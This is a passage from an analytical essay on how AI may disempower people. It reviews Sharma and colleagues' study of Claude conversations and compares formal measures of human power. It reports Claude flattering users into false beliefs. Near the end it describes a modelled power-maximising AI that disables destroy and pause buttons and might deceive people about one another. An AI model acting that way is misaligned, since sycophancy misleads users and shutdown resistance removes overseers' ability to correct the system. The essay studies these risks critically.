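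To check the grading, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's grade matched the person's 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test on a four-level scale, because always answering "mild" would pass it for every grade except "severe". The screening model missed about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have graded moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

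A sample of 50 is too small to establish the rate of something very rare. If the models wrongly graded one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate of distorted beliefs, and the sample would probably not reveal them. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

### What they found

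| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Evidence that it became actual | Actual distortion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms or invents false claims | 0.076% | The user firmly adopts a false belief or acts on it | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | Lower, but above 0.01% | The user adopts a value from the AI and later disowns it | None |
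| Action | The user hands over decisions that express values | Lower, but above 0.01% | The user acts on the AI's guidance and regrets it | 0.018% |

The researchers looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate or severe potential, so dividing the last column by the third doesn't show how often severe potential leads to harm.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5 per cent of those on health. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use. Small rates can still affect many people, since a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

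False beliefs came more often from Claude flattering users than from Claude making things up. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". They took each reply as proof and built a larger theory on it. Other users asked for complete romantic messages and advice on when to send them, then copied the messages word for word. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had chosen to send the messages, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that keeping the final choice over something an AI wrote does not by itself show control over the resulting action.

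Sharma and colleagues found no actual value distortion, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because they required users to express regret in the conversation. Suppose Claude persuades a man that his brother is beneath contempt. The case counts if he tells Claude that evening that he regrets it, but not if he goes on despising his brother for thirty years. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

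Mistakes in the other direction are possible too, because Opus had to decide from the transcript alone whether a belief was false or unfounded. Its instructions include an example of severe potential in which a user thinks her husband is poisoning her and the AI urges her to leave at once. The AI has no good grounds for such confidence, but the user could be one of the rare people who are right about this, and no grader could tell from the conversation.

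### Why people might prefer such conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. About 80 per cent of ratings were positive, and the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. It was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, since someone who hasn't noticed that a belief is false has no reason to complain about it. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values, but regret was part of the evidence used to identify these cases, so they were bound to include many unhappy people.

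The ratings don't prove that people want to give up their judgement, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant. A company that trained its assistant to earn such ratings might still make it more disempowering without meaning to.

Many developers train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer. To test whether one favoured disempowering replies, the researchers used Claude to write 360 conversations that invited such replies, and collected 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly changed as the samples grew, whereas it would have risen steadily if the preference model had favoured them. The preference model therefore neither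 strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

The test has a weakness that matters for the whole study. The grader can judge the assistant's manner instead of what happens to the user, which is what the definition concerns. In one invented conversation, an overwhelmed user who has had no lunch by one o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Two replies tell the user to stop and eat, and one adds that the user knows their own body and work best. The grader classed only the reply without that addition as disempowering. But if both replies lead the user to eat lunch and get back to work, they have the same effect on the user's beliefs, values and actions. The added sentence might encourage people to think for themselves over the years, but a single conversation can't show that.

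In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. People were also discussing personal matters more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to mention their troubles. Or, as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, people may have stopped rating ordinary conversations, so troubling ones made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

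Influence can also build up from one conversation to the next, which they could not observe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power over its user as fast as the user stops second-guessing it. The system's answers affect how fast that happens. So even if a company checks before launch that no single answer can do much harm, later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do.

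### Outcomes or capacities?

Sharma and colleagues say that situational disempowerment concerns "outcomes, not capacities". But when explaining why the lonely man is not disempowered, they say that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond".

The two standards can give different answers. Suppose an AI tells two neighbours that the forest is scrub, and both wrongly believe it. One can walk there and see that it isn't, but the other cannot walk that far and has nobody else to ask. Their beliefs are equally false, but the second neighbour has much less power to correct hers. The woman whose AI wrote a misleading comment for her still has all her capacities, even though the outcome was bad.

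On the most charitable reading, people are situationally empowered when they see, judge and act well on a particular occasion. This definition includes the case of the misleading comment and excludes that of the absent friends. But acting well on one occasion is very different from having power-to, which people can have without using it. People can also be situationally empowered after losing most of their power. A miner who understands exactly why machines replaced him and protests as his conscience demands meets all three conditions, and so does a prisoner who clearly understands her sentence.

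The study therefore measured something closer to autonomy than to power, and its low rates are weak evidence about whether AI is reducing people's influence over companies or governments. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

### When is a false belief a loss of power?

Everyone has some false beliefs, so under this definition everyone is always somewhat disempowered. If a woman thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the mistake won't matter unless she acts on it, for example by booking a flight there to visit parliament. It would be better to count only false beliefs that affect what a person is trying to do. The grading instructions partly do this by treating mistakes about health, money and safety as more serious than others.

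Even an important false belief is not necessarily a loss. A surgeon in 1840 who didn't know that germs cause infection could do less for his patients than a surgeon today, but nobody had taken that power from him. A conversation rightly counts as disempowering only if it makes someone's beliefs *less* accurate, but the grading doesn't always follow this rule. Claude could get a bad grade for failing to challenge a false belief the user already held. Its silence may have made the user more confident in that belief, but that would need evidence.

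True beliefs can also leave people in someone else's power. Suppose an AI tells the woman, correctly, that rare newts live in the forest, and she believes it only because the AI said so. Her beliefs are now more accurate, so by the definition she has gained. But she would also have believed the AI if it had said there were no newts. Whoever controls the AI can decide what she thinks about the forest, even if they have so far told her the truth. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) treats this as a separate danger to autonomy, one that concerns whether a decision is the user's own (its "authorship") rather than whether the beliefs behind it are accurate.

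### Honest persuasion and distorted values

Sharma and colleagues regard values as personal, something that "each person must discover for themselves". An AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own therefore risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. They call the ability to sense directly what matters "valueception". McGilchrist's *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank* explains that the word translates Max Scheler's philosophical term for grasping something's value before any calculation. But McGilchrist believes that value "pre-exists us". If he is right, an AI that brings an indifferent person to care about a forest may have helped her see something real, whereas if values are purely personal, it may have replaced her values with its own.

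On the personal view, authenticity is not always worth protecting. If a man sincerely despises his neighbours' religion, an AI that pressed him into tolerance would make him less authentic, and one that helped him act on his contempt would make him more effective. The researchers seem to accept that empowerment has limits, since they excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, arguing that an AI should not empower harmful goals.

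People also change their values for good reasons, often because someone has argued with them. The study's instructions for identifying actual distortion are meant to allow for this. They list signs of genuine learning, including pushing back, feeling clarity or relief, and reaching a view that fits one's deeper commitments. They count feeling "talked into" a moral position and later rejecting it as signs of distortion, and they contrast a user who says "I've decided" with one who says "you convinced me".

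These signs are unreliable. Someone who gives up meat after learning how farms treat pigs may well say "you convinced me", but honest arguments also convince people. A recruit to a cult often feels clarity and relief. Regret can mislead too. Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner after a long conversation with an AI. Two weeks later he cries and promises to change, and she writes that she should never have listened to the AI. Under the instructions, her regret counts as evidence that the AI led her astray, but her partner may have manipulated her more than the AI did.

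It would help to look at the method of persuasion as well as the user's reaction. An honest persuader gives true and relevant reasons, mentions the main objections and doesn't exploit the listener's fear or loneliness. If an AI tells the woman about newts and about the forty families who need houses, it may change her mind without distorting her values. It could also change her mind dishonestly, by warning her that only selfish people oppose housing. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a subtler method, in which a system presents one option as the caring one and gently repeats it until it feels like the user's own idea. The user agrees to everything, so her consent is not evidence that she decided for herself.

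This standard doesn't require knowing a person's true values in advance, and evaluators can apply much of it to a transcript. It still leaves hard cases. For example, an honest AI that talked to a billion people could make their values more alike without misleading any of them.

### Self-government and lost skills

The same problems arise at work. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy as self-government, which requires both competence and authenticity. The paper applies this concept to particular fields, so a radiologist might lose autonomy in reading scans but keep it everywhere else.

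For Buijsman and colleagues, competence includes knowing when to doubt. A gardener can see that her spade is broken, and a pilot learns what each warning light means, but an AI system often gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Suppose it correctly tells a doctor that a patient has pneumonia. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, the doctor has a true belief and treats the patient as she wants to. Buijsman and colleagues would still see a problem if she can't tell this answer from a mistake, because she then can't reliably track whether her decisions serve her aims.

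The two accounts also treat lost skills differently. In one experiment, students who reviewed each other's work with an AI tool gave specific and relevant suggestions, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers removed the tool. Buijsman and colleagues would call this lost skill a loss of autonomy in one field, which may be harmless if people achieve more overall with the technology. Sharma and colleagues do not count a harmless loss of skill as disempowerment. The two accounts agree about the sailor with GPS, but recording her loss of skill is useful because the satellite signal may fail.

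Buijsman and colleagues suggest that for people's values to be authentic, they must at least be able, in principle, to become aware that those values have changed. Otherwise they can't judge whether the change suits them. In one experiment, people wrote about social media with the help of an AI that secretly favoured one side. They tended to write in favour of that side and to express similar opinions afterwards. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with that side noticed the AI's bias, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

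This condition improves on waiting for regret, because it can apply to someone who is content. But whether people meet it depends largely on how we read "in principle". The participants could have learned of the bias if someone had told them, so perhaps they met the condition. If the condition requires people to notice each change as it happens, hardly anyone meets it, since most people pick up values from friends and colleagues without noticing. Awareness is also not enough, because a person can know how someone bullied her into a new opinion.

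Some threats to autonomy come from the institution around the AI. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a system used in American medicine that predicts whether patients are addicted to opioids. Its records may include painkillers that a patient bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises may lose their licence or face prosecution. A doctor may know that the painkillers were for a pet, want to relieve her patient's pain, and still refuse the prescription. She is situationally disempowered because her action doesn't fit her values, even though there may be nothing wrong with the system's output. Someone reading her exchanges with the system would learn little about the threat of punishment that made her obey.

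Better design can protect people's skills. In a Swedish-led trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the scans independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found a problem. The radiologist kept practising, and screening improved. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) instead proposes training users by letting them experience AI mistakes until they learn when to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert. Nobody has yet tested whether such training reduces the distortions that Sharma and colleagues describe.

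### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often say that it gives them more power. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a study that Google funded. The participants kept video diaries in 2025 and talked to researchers for about two hours in their homes and offices.

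Many people felt more capable and saw more possibilities in their lives. A parent in Singapore who had known nothing about services for an autistic son learned enough to question the clinicians. A flight attendant in Germany learned to make music and became a DJ. Mistakes rarely discouraged people from using the assistants. An American business owner was relying on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors when the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she felt it had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80.

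Such feelings are evidence of real power only if people who have gained power are more likely to have them than people who have not. Users whom Claude assured that they were prophets, for example, probably felt very powerful. If 80% of the users an AI had really helped felt stronger, and so did 80% of those it had merely flattered, we could not tell which group someone was in from the fact that they felt stronger.

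Feeling empowered is better evidence of real empowerment when people can check the result. One man used a chatbot to identify a part and mend a door, and he can see whether the door now closes. The feeling is much weaker evidence when the AI may have affected the judgement people use to assess themselves. Confidence can also be part of a real gain, since people who think they can get a job are more likely to apply.

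The same conversation could count as a benefit in one study and a danger in the other. A participant called Angela credited AI with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired, which Beacock and colleagues report as benefits. If Claude had called her partner "toxic" and told her to leave, Sharma and colleagues' grader might well have rated the conversation as potentially distorting her value judgements. Whether Angela gained power depends on how her partner and manager actually behaved, and on whether she would still endorse her choices after hearing their side.

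Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or last only while people have the chatbot. They also chose people who already used AI every day, so they would have missed anyone who had tried it, felt worse and stopped. The largest gains were among people with unstable lives and little support, perhaps because they had the most to gain. But Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential, and more signs of actual harm, among vulnerable users.

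*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with AI, distinguishes feeling free from having real authority to decide and the practical means to use it. To tell them apart, researchers could take the chatbot away for a week and see what people can still do. They could also check important beliefs against records, or ask relatives and colleagues what has changed. Beacock and colleagues interviewed a friend or relative of four participants in each country, partly to find differences between what people said about themselves and what others saw.

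Most participants felt no more able to influence the labour market, the government or technology. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. If that belief is accurate, it does not disempower her by Sharma and colleagues' definition.

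## AI systems built to maximise human power

Developers build chatbots to give useful answers, and any power users gain from them is a side effect. Some researchers would instead make human power the goal. An AI system built this way would try to leave people able to do many things and let them choose, without having to find out what they want. But engineers can only train a machine to maximise something they can calculate, so they need to express people's power as a number.

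### Control measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a number and called it empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their aim of capturing "how much control or influence" an agent has. The longer name, channel-capacity empowerment, distinguishes it from Kabeer's concept of empowerment, in which people gain choices they had lacked.

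The measure uses mutual information, which is how much someone learns about one thing by observing another. Suppose a woman works a switch in one room, and a man in the next room sees only the lamp it controls. If the switch works, he can tell its position from the lamp. He has learned the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information if both answers were equally likely. If the wire is broken, he learns nothing. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it, the formula is:

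I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

If the action is unknown, H(S′) is the uncertainty about what will happen, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is large when many outcomes are possible and the agent's action determines which one occurs.

Mutual information also depends on how the agent behaves. If the woman never touches the switch, the man learns nothing from the lamp, although she could turn it off at any moment. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore took the highest value that any way of choosing actions would give. For an agent in state s that takes each action a with probability p(a), channel-capacity empowerment is:

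E(s) = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S′)

As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress, this counts only potential influence. It is therefore a kind of power-to.

A simple example is a robot on a grid that can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. From an open square, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave the robot where it was, so its five actions lead to only three squares and its empowerment is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. The robot reaches this maximum by choosing actions so that each of the three squares is equally likely. If it chose all five actions equally often, the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits, because it would stay put three times out of five.

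Now suppose the floor is slippery, so that from an open square the robot reaches the square it chose 80 per cent of the time and each of the other four 5 per cent of the time. Its empowerment falls to 1.2 bits, less than in a corner on a dry floor. If every action led to all five squares with equal probability, its empowerment would be zero, even though it would still travel all over the grid.

| Illustration only | Empowerment in bits |
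|---|---|
| Open square, dry floor | 2.32 |
| Corner, dry floor | 1.58 |
| Open square, each action works 80% of the time | 1.20 |
| Open square, actions make no difference | 0 |

The robot can also look two moves ahead. On a dry floor, it could end up in any of 13 squares from the open position (3.70 bits) but only 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

### Robots that protect people's options

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggest giving robots this measure in place of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. Asimov's robots must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. To follow such laws, a robot would have to understand "harm", whose meaning lawyers still dispute. A robot can calculate a person's empowerment without understanding harm, as long as it can identify the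 person and predict the effects of their actions. People who are trapped, injured or dead can affect very little, so a robot that keeps their empowerment high will tend to keep them safe and avoid obstructing them.

Salge and Polani match each law to a different quantity. For the first law, the robot protects the influence a person's actions have on what that person senses. For the second, it maximises the influence the person's actions have on what the robot senses. It can do this by always reacting to a gesture the same way, so the person learns to use the gesture as a command. For the third, it protects its own empowerment.

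In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The robot moves into the beam to let the person past. It does this only when the person is near the beam, because at other times blocking it would not change what the person could do in the next few steps. In a computer game, a companion character shot the enemies that were about to kill the player, although nobody had programmed it to rescue anyone.

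The robot's own empowerment can give it a reason to avoid people. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close, so its empowerment drops near people. The game character similarly stayed out of the player's line of fire until its designers had it assume that the player meant well. Salge and Polani rely on the second quantity to keep the robot near people. They point out that control over something shared, such as the robot's position, is limited, so if the person has all of it, the robot has none.

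They don't present this as a complete ethics for robots, and its short time horizon is a serious limit. A robot that looks a few steps ahead can stop someone from falling into a pit. But a fishing quota reduces what a crew can do this week so that there will still be fish in twenty years, and the same robot would count the quota as a pure loss. It could look further ahead in principle, but the calculation grows very quickly with each added step.

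### Helping one person at another's expense

The person in the laser simulation is alone with the robot. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the original definition of empowerment "does not extend directly" to settings where several agents affect one another. In such settings, a robot that clears one person's path may block someone else's.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in small simulated worlds. Each world is a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander, an AI assistant, walls, and boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each walk towards a target square and get a new target when they reach it. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's target and help the user reach it. Neither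 kind was rewarded or penalised for its effects on the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They measured the bystander's empowerment as the mutual information under a given way of acting, which is easier to estimate than the maximum.

They tried four sets of abilities, with 100 random layouts for each. The figures show how often the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment:

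| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's target |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, any fall in the bystander's empowerment counts as disempowerment. Figures near half are therefore hard to interpret, because an assistant whose side effects were good as often as bad would also produce them. The 96 per cent figure is much clearer evidence of harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with its plans for the user. If so, the assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because they calculated the user's options using the simplifying assumption that the bystander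 moved at random.

Some assistants harmed the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. An assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there because the user never needed that corner. Other assistants stayed on the bystander's target or in a narrow passage.

The obvious remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached significantly fewer targets. The simulated people did not learn to work around the assistant, though real people might. An AI system that affects many people will still need some rule for weighing one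 person's power against another's, and a sum is only one option.

### A score based on goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes such a rule, together with a different measure of each person's power. Its main objection to channel capacity is that the measure has no connection with anything people might want to achieve. A later paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), gives an example of how this can go wrong. A person has four possible goals and three moves. The assistant can either put those goals within reach or give the person a board of seven switches that have no bearing on any goal. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the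 goals within reach, only 13 histories are possible, or 3.70 bits, because the person reaches one of the four goals at the first, second or third move, or reaches none. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would therefore hand over the board, and the person could reach none of the four goals.

Channel capacity also doesn't account for what people know or how often they make mistakes. If someone rewires a lift so that each button leads to the wrong floor, the channel capacity stays the same, because every button still leads reliably to a different floor. But a visitor who trusts the labels will end up on the wrong floor.

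Heitzig and Potham begin with a list of goals a person might have. For each goal they calculate C, the probability that the person would reach it by trying, with a deduction for delay. This calculation uses a model of how people really behave, including their errors and the social norms they follow, as well as the AI's own expected behaviour. They then combine the goals into the person's power, in bits:

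I = log2 (the sum of C^ζ over all goals)

The number ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and the suggested value is 2. If a woman could reach any of four goals for certain, her power would be log2 4, or 2 bits. If she had only an even chance of reaching whichever she tried for, each goal would contribute a quarter when ζ is 2, and her power would be log2 1, or zero, the same as if she could reach only one goal for certain.

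They derive this formula from conditions that they think any such measure should meet. The measure should depend only on how reliably a person can reach goals, not on which goals they are. Adding an unreachable goal should not change it. An increase in the chance of reaching a likely goal should outweigh an equal decrease in the chance of reaching an unlikely one. When two situations are unrelated, the person's total power should be the sum of their power in each.

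To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with least power:

P = −log2 (the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The larger ξ (xi) is, the more weight the formula gives to the people with the least power. With ξ set at 1, a population of two people scores 0.68 if they have 3 bits and 1 bit of power, and 1 if they have 2 bits each. Giving more power to someone who already has an enormous amount adds almost nothing to the score. Two further steps combine these scores over time and over possible futures, favouring steady and predictable power.

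This protection fails if enough other people gain enough power. With ξ at 2, no gain to three other people who have 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to zero. But if four others each rise above 2 bits, the total goes up and the AI should accept the trade. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham link the idea to minimal individual rights, but rights usually hold no matter how many other people would benefit.

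The formula also assumes a fixed population. One person with 2 bits of power scores 2, but two people with 2 bits each score only 1 together, so adding anyone with finite power lowers the total. An AI that could influence how many children people had would need a different rule. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems, and disputes over who counts as human, when a system affects very large populations.

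### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in several toy situations. In the first, it chooses how many options to offer. If a diner is 20 times as likely to choose the dish she wants as any particular other dish, their formula gives the best menu length as (20 − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is a technical setting. That is 19 dishes when ζ is 2 and about five when ζ is 5. An AI that maximised channel capacity would instead make the menu as long as possible. The diner would get the dish she wanted only 53 per cent of the time with 19 dishes, compared with 83 per cent with five, although Heitzig and Potham describe the 19-dish result as not overwhelming people. The choice of ζ therefore determines the length of the menu, on which diners might have their own views.

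The AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and delay matters slightly, it asks once. This raises the person's chance of getting the right result, discounted for delay, from 89 to 96 per cent. Asking again would lose more through delay than it gained in accuracy. The AI would also commit to future behaviour where it could, because people plan better when they know what it will do.

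The AI's response to being switched off is more worrying. In the model, a person has a pause button and a button that destroys the AI, and the AI can disable either. In most cases it disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. Suppose the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without. If the AI expects the person to pause it more than about one time in eleven, it disables the pause button as well.

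Heitzig and Potham also make predictions that they haven't analysed formally. They expect the AI to follow social norms, divide resources fairly evenly and teach people skills, but they think it might also deceive people about one another. Suppose two farmers each plan to cheat over a shared well, but would share it peacefully if they trusted each other. The AI might tell each that the other is honest, because both could then achieve more. Heitzig and Potham also think the AI might gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can fully understand.

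Heitzig and Potham doubt whether such effects are undesirable, since the AI would produce them only when they increased human power as the formula measures it. This is reassuring only if the formula measures power well. They admit the formula will "almost certainly miss some subtle" aspects, so they want the AI to favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest. They also suggest having the AI plan for its own possible failure, so that it does not make people too dependent on it, and they call for independent critics to attack the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say they do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

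### Can a measure of power do without values?

Both measures are meant to work without a theory of what is good for people. Economists who study freedom of choice have tried something similar. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible conditions leave only one way to rank sets of options:

- Any two sets with a single option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
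- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Suppose one town has only a bus and another has only a train. By the first condition, their residents are equally free to travel. If both towns add a ferry, the third condition implies that they are still equally free. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of options of the same size offer equal freedom. By the second condition, a pair is better than a single option, and the third extends this to larger sets, so a larger set always ranks higher. The only ranking that meets all three conditions is therefore to count the options, which Pattanaik and Xu call the "naive principle".

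The third condition is the easiest to doubt. A new bus service adds little for people who already have one on the same route at the same times, and a great deal for people who have only a train, but the condition doesn't allow for this difference. In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, Sen replied with a more basic objection, that how much freedom a set of options gives depends on the value of the options. A choice among three jobs that would each ruin a worker's health gives less freedom than a choice among three good ones. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, similarly sees a "profound arbitrariness" in counting options.

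This debate applies directly to the AI proposals, which rank situations by counting when each action has only one possible result and people make no mistakes. In that case, channel-capacity empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results an agent can bring about, and Heitzig and Potham's measure is the logarithm of the number of goals a person can reach. Two of Heitzig and Potham's conditions also resemble Pattanaik and Xu's, because they ignore which particular goals are reachable and treat each goal's contribution separately. Accounting for chance and human error makes the count more realistic but still doesn't rank any goal as more worthwhile than another.

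Values still enter through the choice of which goals to count as different. If a designer lists fifty shades of paint as fifty goals and "having friends" as one, an AI can raise a lonely man's score more by giving him paint than by helping him make friends. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. They consider making every possible state of the world a goal, which would remove the need for a list. But someone must then decide how finely the AI's model of the world divides those states, and a model that records paint precisely and friendship crudely would have the same bias.

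The best argument for counting many options is that nobody knows what people will want. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who is unsure whether she will prefer teaching or civil engineering. Keeping both careers open to her is worthwhile, whichever she chooses. The options matter because she might have reason to want them, so a third career that she could never want adds nothing. Foster notes that this approach can turn back into simple counting if one treats every conceivable ranking of the options as equally likely. Assuming complete ignorance about people's preferences is therefore not neutral, since it gives the option of a career the same weight as the option of flipping a light switch.

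Designers could instead learn from data which goals people tend to have, and give those goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which the AI gradually learns what people want. This would solve the light-switch problem but bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. In a village where no girl hopes to be an engineer, the AI would learn that engineering hardly matters to girls and would have little reason to help build a school for them. An AI that treated all goals alike would at least count engineering as much for girls as for boys.

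Choice also isn't the only thing that improves people's lives. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) discusses G. A. Cohen's charge that Sen had an "athletic" image of people, in which life has value only so far as they actively choose most of it. Whether or not the charge is fair to Sen, it would be a good objection to an AI that valued only options. A child benefits from clean water without choosing it, and a second tap that carried cholera would give her another option without making her better off.

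No useful measure of human power can avoid values, but it may not need a complete theory of them. Most people would agree that being able to eat, move about, speak and see friends matters more than being able to switch lamps on and off. A list of such abilities reflects a judgement about what matters, and people can read the list, dispute it and change it. A bias in how an AI divides up the world would be much harder for the people affected to find.

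### Power that depends on the AI

An AI that tried to maximise people's power might still dominate them. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person's chance of reaching a goal depends on how the AI will behave. If the superintelligence that could lock the retired teacher's harbour is certain to leave it open, her chance of sailing is as good as it would be if the AI did not exist. If it also repairs her boat, her score rises. In Pettit's view she is still at its mercy, but that lowers her score only if there is some chance that the AI will stop her. A slave whose master gave him money and let him travel could also score higher than a poor free man.

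Adding control of the AI to the list of goals does not fix this in Heitzig and Potham's example of the two buttons. The person's possible goals there already include pausing and destroying the AI, but the AI still disables the destroy button. A working button adds only one bit to the person's power, while losing the AI's help would reduce that power by more, and permanently. The formula weighs the ability to remove the AI against the person's other options, whereas republicans think this ability is what makes those options secure.

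The AI's binding commitments are a partial answer. If the AI truly could not lock the harbour, the teacher would no longer depend on its goodwill. But in the proof that commitments help, the AI commits itself to the policy it would have followed anyway. People can then predict its behaviour better, but they have no more say in it. They would have more control if they wrote the commitments themselves and could later change them.

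An AI built to maximise human power may have a reason to protect its own off switch, since people could lose power by using it. This is dangerous if the AI is able to protect the switch, but not if it is a household robot that its owner can unplug. Designers could add a rule that the AI must never interfere with the switch, however much power people would lose by using it. People might then destroy a helpful system by mistake and end up able to do less, but they already take a similar risk when they vote out a competent government.
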